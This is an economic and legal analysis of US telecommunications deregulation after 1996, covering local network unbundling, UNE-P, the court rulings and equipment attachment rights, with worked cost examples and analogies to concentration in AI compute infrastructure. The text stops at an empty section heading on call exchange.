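# Telecommunications deregulation as a precedent for concentration in AI compute infrastructure

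## Telephone, cable and wireless markets before 1996, and what the Act changed

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 rewrote the rules of competition for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies in the United States. It was the first major revision of the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates these industries. Congress lifted many limits on what communications companies could own and which lines of business they could enter. It also required the owners of local telephone networks to let competitors use those networks. In the years that followed, some markets grew more concentrated and others gained new competitors, and people still disagree about which provisions to credit or blame.

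This history bears on artificial intelligence because a fairly small group of companies owns much of the world's AI compute (the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them). Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025) point out in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* that current proposals to make large technology companies share assets with their rivals are much like the telephone rules of the 1990s. Both worked at the FCC while it was implementing the Act and came away skeptical of some of those rules.

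### Why regulators saw a natural monopoly

For most of the twentieth century American regulators treated local telephone service as a natural monopoly. Schwartz (1996), an economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers who wrote *Telecommunications Reform in the United States* just after the Act passed, gives the standard definition: one firm can supply any relevant quantity at lower cost than several firms could. If C(q) is the cost of serving q customers, the test for two firms is

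C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of splitting the customers between them.

In a hypothetical town with 100,000 telephone lines, a network of wires costs $10 million a year to own and maintain however many lines are in use, and each active line adds $20. One firm can serve the town for $12 million, or $120 a line. Two firms with half the town each spend $11 million, for a total of $22 million, or $220 a line. An uneven split is worse for the smaller firm. If the incumbent (the established firm that already owns the network) keeps 80,000 lines and an entrant (a firm trying to compete with it) wins 20,000, the incumbent's cost is $145 a line and the entrant's is $520.

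The $10 million is a fixed cost, so the cost per line falls as the firm grows, which economists call economies of scale. For a telephone company, much of the fixed cost was also sunk. A trench full of copper wire has no other use, so an entrant that fails gets little of its money back. The incumbent has already spent its money, so it can cut its price a long way toward $20 and still cover the cost of each extra line. An investor who foresees that price war may never pay for the second network.

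Customers had their own reasons to prefer the larger firm. Nuechterlein and Shelanski describe a hypothetical midwestern city in 1900 with two telephone companies whose networks do not connect. Most people would choose the company with 80 percent of the lines over the one with 20 percent, because the people they want to call are on it. This is a network effect: the service becomes more valuable to each customer as more customers join. Network effects and scale economies both favor large firms, but the first raise the value of the service while the second lower its cost, so a law that deals with one can leave the other unchanged. Switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing suppliers, also discouraged customers from leaving. A household that changed its local telephone company risked losing its number.

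These forces may explain only part of the monopoly. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 and its Impact* (Economides, 1998) notes that around 1900 many regional markets had more than one telephone company, until the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T, absorbed most of the others. States also restricted competition by law, typically giving one company an exclusive franchise in each area, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999). While those franchises were in force, nobody could test whether a second network would survive.

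Cost conditions also change. Suppose the made-up network has the same $10 million fixed cost but 10 million customers, which is closer to a long-distance route between big cities than to the wires of one town. Service then costs $21 a customer with one firm and $22 with two. This is still a natural monopoly under the formal test, but the waste from a second network is $1 a customer, down from $100. Schwartz argues that competition can be the better choice in such cases because it reduces inefficiency, speeds up innovation and avoids the cost of regulation.

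### The regulated monopoly and its breakup

Regulators gave each telephone company a territory largely free of competitors. In return, the company accepted common carriage, the duty to serve all comers on just and nondiscriminatory terms, and charged prices that a public commission approved. Commissions usually approved prices that gave the company a fair return on the value of its investment. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Verizon Communications v. FCC* (2002), traced the federal version of this arrangement to the railroad law of 1887, which Congress extended to telephone rates in 1910.

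The weakness of rate regulation was that the company knew its own costs and the commission mostly did not. For example, a utility had reason to write off its equipment slowly, because it earned a return on the value not yet written off. In 1997 regulated local companies spread the cost of their assets over 14.4 years on average, compared with 7.4 years for unregulated competitors. Commissions also made city and business customers pay extra to hold down rural charges, in the name of universal service (affordable telephones for nearly everyone). That gave regulators a reason of their own to be wary of new competitors, who would first pursue the customers who were overpaying. The FCC later tried price caps, which fell by some 2 to 3 percent a year to reflect productivity growth and let a company keep whatever it saved beyond that. According to the Court, all of these methods rested on the assumption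 that the monopoly would last.

By the mid-twentieth century, the Bell System supplied local service, long-distance service and telephone equipment almost everywhere. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to make AT&T sell its equipment maker, Western Electric, but settled in 1956 for a promise that AT&T would stay out of the computer business. The department brought a larger case in 1974. New companies such as MCI had started selling long-distance service, but they needed Bell's local wires to reach their customers' telephones. Those wires were a bottleneck, meaning an input that rivals need, cannot duplicate at reasonable cost and must get from a firm that may compete with them. The Bell companies refused to connect the newcomers or made connection needlessly hard.

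AT&T's 1982 settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984. AT&T kept long distance and equipment. Its local companies became seven regional firms, the Bell companies, which the settlement barred from long-distance service and equipment manufacturing. This was structural separation, a ban on owning both an infrastructure business and the businesses that depend on it. Schwartz explains that when regulators hold down a firm's prices in its monopoly market, the firm can recover the lost profit in a neighboring market, either by shifting costs onto its monopoly customers or by giving rivals worse access to the bottleneck. Barring the firm from the neighboring market removes most of its motive to do either.

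Economides reports that AT&T's share of long-distance minutes fell from 85 percent to 53 percent by the end of 1996, and that its average revenue per minute fell by 62 percent between 1984 and 1996. In local service, the seven companies were still monopolies, each in its own region, and every long-distance call had to begin and end on a local network. Economides puts the typical cost of completing a call at $0.002 a minute, while NYNEX, the Bell company for New York and New England, charged long-distance companies $0.032. He advocated opening the local networks, which is a reason for caution about his figures, but a price sixteen times cost suggests that neither regulation nor competition was keeping it down.

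### Separate rules for cable, broadcasting and wireless

Cable companies needed franchises from local governments, which could grant monopolies until Congress prohibited exclusive franchises in 1992. A 1970 FCC rule, which Congress wrote into law in 1984, barred local telephone companies from selling television in their own service areas. Its stated aim was to protect young cable companies from the telephone companies, which controlled the poles and conduits that cable needed. Schwartz thinks the rule had outlived that purpose by the mid-1980s and may also have kept cable companies out of telephone service. So the two kinds of company with a wire into most American homes did not compete. *Was the 1996 Telecommunications Act successful in promoting competition?* (Brookings, 2016) suggests that, as a result, neither put much priority on upgrading its network.

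Radio and television stations held federal licenses, and regulators relied mainly on ownership limits, which cap how many stations, subscribers or licenses one firm may hold. For instance, no television owner could reach more than 25 percent of the national audience. Wireless telephone companies also used federally licensed spectrum, under a separate section of communications law.

### What Congress changed in 1996

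The Telecommunications Act of 1996 contains two main kinds of provision, and separating them makes most arguments about its legacy clearer.

| Market | Limits lifted or loosened | Openings required |
|---|---|---|
| Local telephone | State and local bans on competing carriers | Interconnection, unbundling, resale, number portability |
| Long distance | Ban on the Bell companies, state by state, on conditions | Access to the Bell company's local network, under a 14-item checklist |
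| Radio | National limit on stations abolished; local limits raised | None |
| Television | National limit on stations abolished; audience ceiling raised to 35 percent | None comparable |
| Cable | Price regulation above the basic tier to end in March 1999; telephone companies free to sell video | Set-top boxes from independent makers |
| Wireless | Joint marketing with wired telephone service allowed | General duty to interconnect; curbs on local refusals of antenna sites |

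The first row of the table shows that the division is not exact. Striking down a state's ban on competition is clearly deregulation, but it helps entrants, while lifting an ownership limit mainly helps existing owners grow.

The Act opened local telephony through access rules, which legally require the owner of a facility to let others use it or connect to it on set terms. These rules match the barriers described earlier fairly closely. Interconnection requires networks to exchange traffic with one another, which addresses network effects because a customer of the smallest company can then call everyone. Unbundling requires the incumbent to lease separate parts of its network to rivals at regulated prices, and was meant to give entrants a share in its scale economies. Entrants could also buy the incumbent's finished service at a wholesale price and resell it. Number portability lets customers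 keep their numbers when they change companies, which lowers switching costs.

These duties varied by type of company. Every telecommunications carrier had to interconnect, and every local telephone company had to offer number portability, but only incumbent local companies had to unbundle their networks. Mobile companies did not count as local telephone companies unless the FCC decided otherwise, so most of the duties did not apply to them.

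The Act let a Bell company sell long-distance service to customers in its own region only after it had opened its local network there and the FCC had approved its application. The radio provisions had no such condition. Congress also added a new limit that, with some exceptions, barred a local telephone company from buying more than 10 percent of a cable company in its service area, and vice versa. Congress hoped the two would compete, which they were unlikely to do under one owner.

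"Deregulation" accurately describes about half of the law. The Senate Commerce Committee (1995), in its report on the bill, then titled the *Telecommunications Competition and Deregulation Act of 1995*, promised a "pro-competitive, de-regulatory" framework. But the local telephone provisions created new duties and put public officials in charge of prices that had not existed before. Senator John Breaux of Louisiana, a leading backer, told the Senate that incumbents would have to "let the competitors come in and try to beat your economic brains out." The U.S. Supreme Court, quoting him in 2002, found that Congress had for the first time written a rate-setting law to reorganize markets, not just to balance the interests of buyers and sellers.

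Justice Stephen Breyer disagreed in part. In a passage quoted in FindLaw's *Implications of the Supreme Court's Verizon v. FCC Decision*, he called the Act "a deregulatory statute" and complained that the FCC's sharing rules had produced a highly regulated marketplace. He still read the Act as requiring regulators to set prices that would draw in new firms, but he thought the FCC had gone too far. Schwartz had called the choice between regulation and deregulation misleading in March 1996, and he seems right, because freeing a monopolist before any competitor has arrived may simply leave it both unregulated and a monopolist.

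### Measuring concentration

Lifting an ownership limit did not make every merger legal, because Congress left the antitrust laws in force. American antitrust agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market with many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

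40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. A merger of the two largest would add 2,400. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* puts moderately concentrated markets between 1,000 and 1,800. *Guideline 1* of the department's 2023 merger guidelines classifies markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

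The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is a useful measure of concentration only if the market is defined correctly. If the seven Bell companies had been equal in size and had supplied all the local service in the country, the national HHI would have been about 1,430, which sounds moderate. But a household in Chicago could not buy service from the Bell company in Atlanta, so the HHI in each city would have been 10,000, the value for a monopoly.

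### The layers of AI supply

The AI industry, with which this report compares the telecom cases, has roughly four layers. At the bottom, companies design and manufacture specialized chips. Above them are the data centers, whose owners use the chips themselves or rent them out as cloud services. The largest owners are the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle). Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In the third layer, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use this compute to train and run models. In the fourth, other companies build applications on the models, usually through a paid programming interface (API), under terms known as model access. Some firms work in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains its own models and sells applications, so it can supply an input to companies it also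 competes with, much as AT&T did with MCI. Whether that input is a bottleneck depends on whether the rival could buy it elsewhere or build it at a reasonable cost, and the answer may differ for chips, data centers and models.

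## Leasing the local telephone network to rivals, 1996 to 2005

The 1996 Act left the FCC to decide which parts of the local telephone network rivals had a right to lease, based on how badly they needed them. The agency made several attempts over nine years, and courts rejected most of them. Meanwhile, entrants, known as competitive local exchange carriers (CLECs), signed up millions of customers and served them over the incumbents' wires and switches. The FCC withdrew the main form of leasing in 2005, and economists still argue about whether the policy had failed or had not been given enough time.

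### What incumbents had to lease, and at what price

Section 251(c)(3) of the U.S. Code (*Interconnection*) requires an incumbent to give any requesting carrier access to "network elements on an unbundled basis at any technically feasible point." The main elements are the loop (the wire between a customer and the telephone company's switch), the switch itself (the equipment that directs calls) and transport (the lines between switches). The FCC's list also included supporting systems, such as those an entrant needs to order and bill for a line.

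Section 251(d)(2) limits the duty to lease network elements. For proprietary elements, the FCC must consider whether access is "necessary." For all others, it must consider whether lack of access would "impair" the entrant's ability to offer its service. Section 251 defines neither word. If any extra cost counts as impairment, almost every element qualifies, because newcomers nearly always have higher costs. If impairment means that no efficient rival could manage without the element, the FCC may be able to require little more than leasing of the loop.

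Section 252, in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for negotiation, arbitration, and approval of agreements* (2015), sets two pricing rules. An entrant that resells the incumbent's finished service pays the retail price minus the costs the incumbent avoids, such as marketing and billing. An entrant that leases elements of the network pays a price "based on the cost" of providing them, which may include a reasonable profit. The two companies negotiate first. If they can't agree, either can ask the state utility commission to arbitrate, and the commission must finish within nine months of the original request to negotiate. So the states set the actual prices, but they had to use the FCC's method.

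The FCC (1996) released its rules on August 8, 1996, the last day Congress allowed. It interpreted "cost" as total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002) describes how a state commission applies this method. The commission estimates what an element would cost with the most efficient technology now available and the cheapest network layout, taking only the locations of the incumbent's switching buildings as given. It then adds a reasonable share of common costs.

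In a hypothetical example, an incumbent spent $1,200 on a loop that an efficient company could install today for $900. If depreciation and the return on capital together come to 15 percent a year, these charges are $15 a month on the historical cost and $11.25 on the forward-looking cost. Adding $3.75 for maintenance and common costs gives a monthly price of $18.75 under the historical method and $15 under TELRIC. The historical price could be the lower one if the incumbent had already written off most of the loop. But equipment prices were falling, and a federal appeals court later noted that both sides seemed to accept that TELRIC prices would be well below what the incumbents had spent.

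Some entrants leased every element of the incumbent's line, including the switch, as a package called the unbundled network element platform, or UNE-P. The economist Alfred Kahn pointed out the contradiction in regulators taking the network apart to help entrants and then putting it back together for them. UNE-P was physically much the same as resale, but it was priced under the rule for network elements. Hazlett (2006), in *Rivalrous Telecommunications Networks With and Without Mandatory Sharing*, reports that resale typically gave entrants 15 to 25 percent off the retail price, while analysts put the average UNE-P discount at about 50 percent in 2003.

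### What an entrant could earn on a line

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the two discounts, which are close to Hazlett's figures. A customer pays $40 a month. Selling, billing and customer service cost the entrant $7. An entrant that builds its own network spends $600 for every home the network passes, whether or not the household subscribes, or $7.50 a month at 15 percent a year. Each active line costs another $3 to run. If 10 percent of households subscribe, each customer must cover the cost of passing ten homes.

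| Dollars per customer per month | Resale, 20% discount | UNE-P, 50% discount | Own network, 10% take-up | Own network, 50% take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Payment to incumbent | 32 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of own network | 0 | 0 | 78 | 18 |
| Selling, billing, service | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Entrant's margin | 1 | 13 | −45 | 15 |

If t is the share of homes that subscribe, the margin from building is $30 − $7.50/t. This exceeds the $1 margin from resale when t is above 26 percent, but it exceeds the $13 margin from UNE-P only when t is above 44 percent. Cheap leasing therefore makes building less attractive where the entrant expects a modest market share.

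The FCC hoped that a second effect would be stronger. An entrant could lease lines until it had enough customers to fill a network, then build its own. Economists call this the stepping-stone theory, and MCI provides a respectable precedent, having resold long-distance service before building its own network. In the example, though, an entrant that has reached 30 percent of homes by leasing would earn $5 a line if it built and $13 if it kept leasing. It would keep leasing unless it expected the lease price to rise or the lease to end. Hausman and Sidak (1999), in *A Consumer-Welfare Approach to the Mandatory Unbundling of Telecommunications Networks*, proposed an expiry date for each leasing duty, which entrants could extend only by proving that consumers would suffer without it. They first submitted the article to the FCC on behalf of a telephone industry association, but the proposal would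 have addressed a real gap in the theory.

### Who bears the risk

The incumbents also objected that entrants could lease pieces of a local network by the month, while the network itself was a sunk investment that lasted for decades. Hausman and Sidak (2007), in *Telecommunications Regulation*, call this a "free option" because the entrant can keep the lease while business is good and end it when business is bad.

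Suppose an incumbent is considering spending $1,000 a line on new equipment that it can't resell if demand is weak. Each line will bring in $1,500 over its life if demand is strong and $700 if it is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely (both figures are invented and in today's money). The expected value is $1,100, so the company invests. Now suppose rivals can lease the line month by month, at a price that adds up to its $1,000 cost over its life. If demand is strong, they lease it and the owner gets $1,000. If demand is weak, they don't, and the owner gets $700. The expected value falls to $850, so the company doesn't invest. To break even, it would need a lease price that adds up to $1,300.

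The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that rivals take every line when demand is strong. Regulators could also have fixed the problem without ending the lease, by requiring longer commitments from entrants or raising the price to reflect the risk. The Supreme Court pointed out in 2002 that the FCC had left state commissions considerable freedom to raise the price by allowing faster depreciation and a higher return on capital, though how much they used that freedom is a separate question.

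The objection is also much weaker for old wires than for new ones. The incumbents had built most of their copper loops as protected monopolies, and the FCC argued that they had had years to recover much of the cost through their rates. Requiring them to lease those loops could not discourage construction that was already finished, although it could discourage upkeep and upgrades. In 2003 the FCC made roughly this distinction when it exempted new fiber to the home from most sharing requirements but kept them for copper loops.

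### The rules in court

The incumbents and many state commissions challenged the FCC's 1996 rules almost immediately. In 1997 a federal appeals court threw out the pricing rules because it thought pricing belonged to the states. The Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in January 1999, in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board*. It held that the FCC could choose the pricing method, but it struck down the agency's list of network elements that incumbents had to lease. The justices thought the FCC had made the word "impairment" meaningless by applying it to any increase in cost or drop in quality, and by ignoring what entrants could obtain outside the incumbent's network.

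William Barr, who argued that part of the case for the incumbents, said in a statement on Verizon's website that the ruling "sounds the death knell of sham unbundling." His prediction was wrong because the Court had also ruled that incumbents could not separate elements that were already connected before leasing them, and that an entrant did not need to own any facilities. Those two rulings cleared the way for UNE-P, which had hardly any customers before 1999.

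The FCC still had to write a new list of elements. NTIA, the telecommunications office of the Commerce Department, suggested requiring an entrant to show that doing without an element would "appreciably and adversely" affect its service, given the available alternatives. Hausman and Sidak wanted a stricter test, borrowed from antitrust law, that required a separate finding of market power for each element in each area. The list the FCC adopted in November 1999 was still long and applied largely nationwide.

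The next dispute was over the TELRIC pricing method. In 2000 the same appeals court held that the Act required prices based on the actual cost of the incumbent's network, not the cost of a hypothetical one. In May 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the word "cost" was too flexible to rule the method out. The incumbents had also argued that nobody would ever build what they could lease at the price of a perfectly efficient network. The majority replied that TELRIC prices were not that low in practice. They were based on the incumbent's existing building locations, and they lagged behind technology because state rate cases took time. In addition, an entrant that built something better would not push lease prices down until its competitors could get the same equipment.

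The majority's strongest evidence was the $55 billion that entrants said they had invested in new facilities from 1996 through 2000, a figure the incumbents did not contest. That investment refutes the claim that nobody would build. But the period ends at the height of an investment boom, and Hazlett reports that entrants' annual capital spending fell by 85 percent between 2000 and 2003. The $55 billion figure no longer reflected the state of the market when the Court relied on it.

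But the entrants suffered a defeat in the same month, when the federal appeals court in Washington decided the first of two cases that the United States Telecom Association, the incumbents' trade group, brought against the FCC. In this ruling, known as USTA I, the court rejected the new list because the FCC had again relied on cost disadvantages that newcomers face in any industry. It also struck down the line-sharing rule, which let broadband companies lease part of a telephone line, because the FCC had not properly considered competition from cable.

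The FCC tried again in August 2003. It stopped requiring incumbents to share lines, but still required them to lease switches for serving residential and small business customers, which preserved UNE-P. It left state commissions to decide where entrants could manage without those switches. In March 2004, in USTA II, the Washington court threw out these switching rules too. It held that the FCC could not delegate such decisions to the states and had not justified its national finding that entrants needed the incumbents' switches.

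In *Verizon v. Trinko*, a customer of AT&T's local service claimed that Verizon had monopolized the market by handling rivals' orders badly. The Supreme Court held in January 2004 that breaking the Act's sharing duties was not in itself an antitrust violation. So if the FCC withdrew one of those duties, entrants could not expect to restore it through an ordinary monopolization suit.

In June 2004 the Bush administration and the FCC decided not to appeal USTA II. The FCC issued stopgap rules in August, and in October the Supreme Court refused to hear appeals from AT&T, MCI and an association of state regulators. In February 2005 the FCC adopted an order that phased out UNE-P but left most copper loops available to entrants with their own switches. AT&T and MCI, the two most prominent users of UNE-P, announced that they would leave the local market, and soon afterward two Bell companies, SBC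 and Verizon, agreed to buy them.

Before that, the two sides had tried to negotiate. Hausman and Sidak (2005), in *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose?*, report that in April 2004 AT&T was willing to pay $1 to $4 a month above the regulated price of a line, according to Deutsche Bank. Verizon was offering lines at $1.50 to $5.50 above its regulated average. The ranges overlap, which suggests that TELRIC had set prices below a commercial level, but perhaps not far below. The offers are limited evidence of a commercial price, because federal officials were pressing both sides to settle and nobody knew what rules would come next.

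### How many lines entrants won

In 1996 competitors had less than 1 percent of residential lines. By June 2003, according to FCC figures, they had 14.7 percent of all local lines, or nearly 27 million. By 2004 they had about 29 million lines, or about 16 percent, and the incumbents had 152 million.

The rivals' own facilities grew much more slowly. Resale peaked at almost 5.4 million lines in 2000 and fell below 3.5 million by the middle of 2002, while lines on leased elements grew from 1.5 million to 11.5 million over about the same period, probably because the discounts differed. Of the rivals' 29 million lines in 2004, about 16 million were UNE-P, 4 million combined a leased loop with the rival's own switch, and 2 million were resale. Only 7 million ran over competing networks, and cable companies owned about 3 million of those.

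UNE-P accounted for roughly one in eleven local lines in the country, and it was probably near its peak, since AT&T and MCI made plans that summer to stop offering it. Customers still on it after 2005 needed their carrier to sign a commercial contract with the incumbent or use another supplier's switch, or else they had to change telephone company.

Entrants did better in business districts. *Sending the Right Signals* (Hazlett, Bazelon and colleagues, 2004), a report for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, put their share at about 25 percent of business lines in December 2003 and 14 percent of the residential and small business market. Businesses were among the customers overpaying under the old rates, so entrants had more to gain by serving them, and one fiber line to an office tower could reach many customers. The FCC also found entrants leasing capacity to one another in these districts, but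 it found no comparable wholesale market in loops or switches for households.

### Did leasing discourage building?

Hausman and Sidak's 2005 study, which the mobile company Vodafone commissioned, is a well-known case against unbundling. It compares the records of the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Canada and Germany with four predictions that regulators had made: that unbundling would lower retail prices, that rival networks could not get started without it, that individual entrants would move from leased to owned lines, and that a wholesale market would develop. Hausman and Sidak conclude that the American record fails to support almost all of them, with the wholesale market for large businesses as a partial exception.

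The comparison is useful mainly as a set of case histories. Britain's regulator refused to open the incumbent's lines in 1996 to protect the investments of cable companies and other rivals, then changed its mind at the end of the decade, largely to promote broadband. New Zealand watched the American experience for several years and decided against full unbundling after estimating the costs and benefits. But countries that made different choices already had different networks, and five countries are too few to separate the effect of a sharing rule from other factors.

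To test the stepping-stone theory, Hausman and Sidak followed 17 American entrants. Four of them increased the share of lines they owned between the first and second quarters of 2000, and five did between the second and fourth quarters. The test is weak because nine months is too short to build a local network, UNE-P was only starting to spread, and one company in the sample already owned all of its lines, so it could not have increased its share.

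Their aggregate figures are harder to dismiss. Entrants served 23.9 percent of their lines over leased elements in December 1999 and 58.5 percent in June 2003. According to Hazlett, the number of lines on entrants' own networks, excluding cable, fell from 4.1 million at the end of 2000 to 3.2 million in mid-2003. He finds a correlation of nearly −1 between those lines and UNE-P lines. However, the FCC published these numbers only twice a year, so the correlation uses only a few data points, and any two series that move steadily in opposite directions will produce a similar result. Several entrants also went bankrupt during those years, which would have reduced construction under any leasing rule.

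Comparisons between states avoid some of this problem, because the crash hit every state while lease prices varied. Hausman and Sidak summarize two such studies. Robert Crandall, Allan Ingraham and Hal Singer found that entrants owned a smaller share of their lines in states where leasing was cheap relative to building, and that this share grew more slowly there. James Eisner and Dale Lehman found less facilities-based entry in states with lower lease prices. They did not find that low prices brought more entry overall, except where the Bell company had won permission to sell long-distance service. These studies are the best evidence that cheap leasing crowded out construction, and they are consistent with the arithmetic above, but they don't rule out that entrants would have built later.

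It is less clear whether leasing discouraged the incumbents from investing, partly because so much of the research came from the companies involved in the dispute. Robert Willig and three colleagues, working for AT&T, compared 48 states and found that a 1 percent lower UNE-P price was associated with 2.1 to 2.9 percent more growth in Bell investment, which seemed to suggest that competition encouraged the Bells to invest. But they used prices from June 2002 to explain investment from 1996 to 2001. Crandall repeated the comparison with other price data and found no reliable effect on spending in 2000 and 2001. He also found that in 2002 and 2003 the Bells cut spending most in the states that had lowered UNE-P prices. A study for Verizon by Thomas Hazlett and two others also found a negative effect on investment.

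Hazlett reports that the Bells' capital spending fell from about $22 billion in 1996 to about $17 billion in 2003, a drop of 34 percent after inflation. He argues that a recession alone would not have pushed spending below its pre-boom level. That seems fair, but customers were also moving to mobile phones and cable, which gave the Bells less reason to invest in their lines. The Chamber of Commerce report attributes more than $20 billion in lost investment by incumbents to regulation, but any such figure depends on a guess about what the incumbents would have spent otherwise.

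There is little evidence that the policy lowered local telephone prices. Hausman and Sidak report that the consumer price index for local telephone charges rose by 2.96 percent a year after the Act, compared with 1.21 percent in the years before it. Changes in federal line charges explain part of the difference. The average urban residential rate, before taxes and fees, rose from $13.71 in 1996 to $14.55 in 2002, or about 1 percent a year, less than general inflation. State regulators were still holding down many of these rates, so competition may have had little room to reduce them.

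Households gained more on long distance. Hausman and Sidak, in earlier work with Gregory Leonard, compared states where a Bell company had entered the long-distance market with states where it had not. The average customer's long-distance bill was 8 to 11 percent lower in the states with Bell entry, and entrants' share of local lines was substantially higher. The average local bill did not change significantly. The Act's bargain over long distance apparently helped consumers in the states where it was completed.

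### Did sharing fail, or did it end too early?

Economides (2004), in *Telecommunications Regulation*, blames the incumbents for the delay. He argues that in the summer of 1996 the Bell companies decided to hold off competition as long as possible, even if that kept them out of the long-distance market for a while. The Act had no penalty for delay, and Congress had overestimated how much the companies wanted to enter long distance. Arbitrations dragged on, and lawsuits left entrants unsure what they would have to pay. The dates support part of his case.

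The FCC rejected five Bell applications to sell long distance in 1997 and 1998. It approved the first, for New York, in December 1999. By the end of 2001 it had approved applications for only nine states, and most of the other 39 in which the Bells operated followed in 2002 and 2003. Entrants could lease lines before an approval, but according to Hazlett, the approval process gave them substantially better terms. The TELRIC pricing rules were legally secure only from May 2002, and the USTA II decision came 22 months later. In most of the country, investors did not get the combination of settled prices, workable ordering systems and a few years to gather customers before building.

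This argument explains why entrants didn't build early on, but it explains less well why they moved further away from building as leasing became easier. UNE-P grew from about a third of leased lines in 1999 to about four fifths in 2004, so even the intermediate step, in which an entrant leases the loop and buys its own switch, accounted for a shrinking share. Legal uncertainty may also have discouraged building, since a company that doubts the rules will survive has good reason not to invest in equipment that depends on them. But an entrant that expected to lose UNE-P also had a reason to prepare for it. AT&T announced in July 2004 that it would shift to its own switches and to internet telephony, but it then sold itself to SBC.

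Hazlett thinks events after 2004 prove the skeptics right. Cable companies added 156,000 telephone households in 2003, when UNE-P was spreading, and more than 1.9 million in 2005, when it was ending. He argues that cable companies had held back because regulators were giving their competitors lines at half price. This is plausible, and stock analysts said similar things at the time. But Comcast, which bought AT&T's cable systems in 2002, stopped marketing telephone service to new customers, leaving Cox nearly alone in that business. Internet telephony was also maturing, and Cox estimated that it had cut equipment costs per telephone customer from just over $500 to under $300. Cable telephony would probably have grown quickly after 2004 even if UNE-P had survived, though perhaps not as quickly.

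The cable companies also already had a television wire into nearly every home. Their example shows that a second network can enter the telephone business without leasing from the first, but not that a company with no wires will build some once leasing ends. The two largest companies without wires left the market instead. Investors do not seem to have expected the Bells to gain much from the end of UNE-P. In the three weeks around the June 2004 decision not to appeal, the shares of the three largest Bell companies barely moved relative to the market, although their prices may have reflected some of the news since March.

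On balance, the evidence suggests that sharing under UNE-P was a poor way to get new networks built, and that more time would probably not have helped unless the price changed. It did give households another choice of telephone company while the rules lasted. The more promising design, in which entrants get cheap access at first and know in advance when the price will rise or the lease will end, was never tried in American local telephony.

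## Interconnection, equipment attachment and number portability

Some access rules for telephone networks did not require the incumbent to lease anything, and these have attracted much less criticism than the leasing rules. Interconnection counters network effects, number portability lowers switching costs, and an older right to attach equipment ended the incumbent's control over what customers plugged into its lines. None of these rules addressed economies of scale. Nuechterlein and Shelanski point out that large office buildings in Manhattan had competing networks before 1996, but suburban households did not.

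### The right to attach equipment

For decades AT&T's tariff, its published terms of service, prohibited customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T applied the ban even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental." AT&T revised the tariff but still prohibited devices that linked its network to other systems.

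One of these was the Carterfone, which connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. An operator put the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. Thomas Carter's company in Dallas sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers not to use them. Carter filed an antitrust suit, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC.

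Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, wrote for the FCC that the ban was unlawful because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T had argued that it could not be responsible for the telephone system unless it controlled every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. Johnson replied that telephone companies could still exclude devices that caused actual harm and could set reasonable technical standards. If they later revised those standards, the owner of an outdated device would have to rebuild it or stop using it. The FCC's hearing examiner had wanted to allow the Carterfone but keep the general ban. The commissioners struck down the whole ban so that other manufacturers would not each have to bring a case.

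The decision let AT&T propose the new terms, and AT&T used them to keep control of the most important device. According to a later FCC order, its next tariff required the telephone company to supply any equipment that sent dialing signals, including the ordinary telephone. The argument about harm also continued. According to the website History of Computer Communications, an association of state regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded in April 1973 that this equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' equipment. The dispute faded after the FCC adopted technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, along with a standard telephone jack, the RJ-11.

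Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, reports in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the number of firms making telephone equipment nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. The standard jack came later, so it can't explain the increase, though the expectation of a more open market might. Lawrence also credits the change in policy with the fax machine, the answering machine and the modem. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) makes a similar claim while arguing that AI companies should have to treat the developers who use their models equally. But all three devices existed in some form before 1968. The right to attach equipment probably did more to create a mass market for them than to bring about their invention, since manufacturers no longer had to persuade the telephone company first.

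According to Lawrence, the local Bell companies also went from buying 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 to 58 percent four years later. This drop is mainly evidence about the breakup of the Bell System. AT&T kept Western Electric but no longer owned the local companies, so those companies had less reason to favor it. A customer's right to plug in a modem did not directly affect what telephone companies bought.

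Olley and Pakes (1992), in *The Dynamics Of Productivity In The Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation, although the average plant did not improve any faster than before. The gain came from productive plants expanding while unproductive ones shrank or closed, as one would expect if buyers had become free to choose their suppliers. The study can't separate the effect of the attachment rules from the effects of the breakup of AT&T and rapid technological change.

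### Exchanging calls and paying for them

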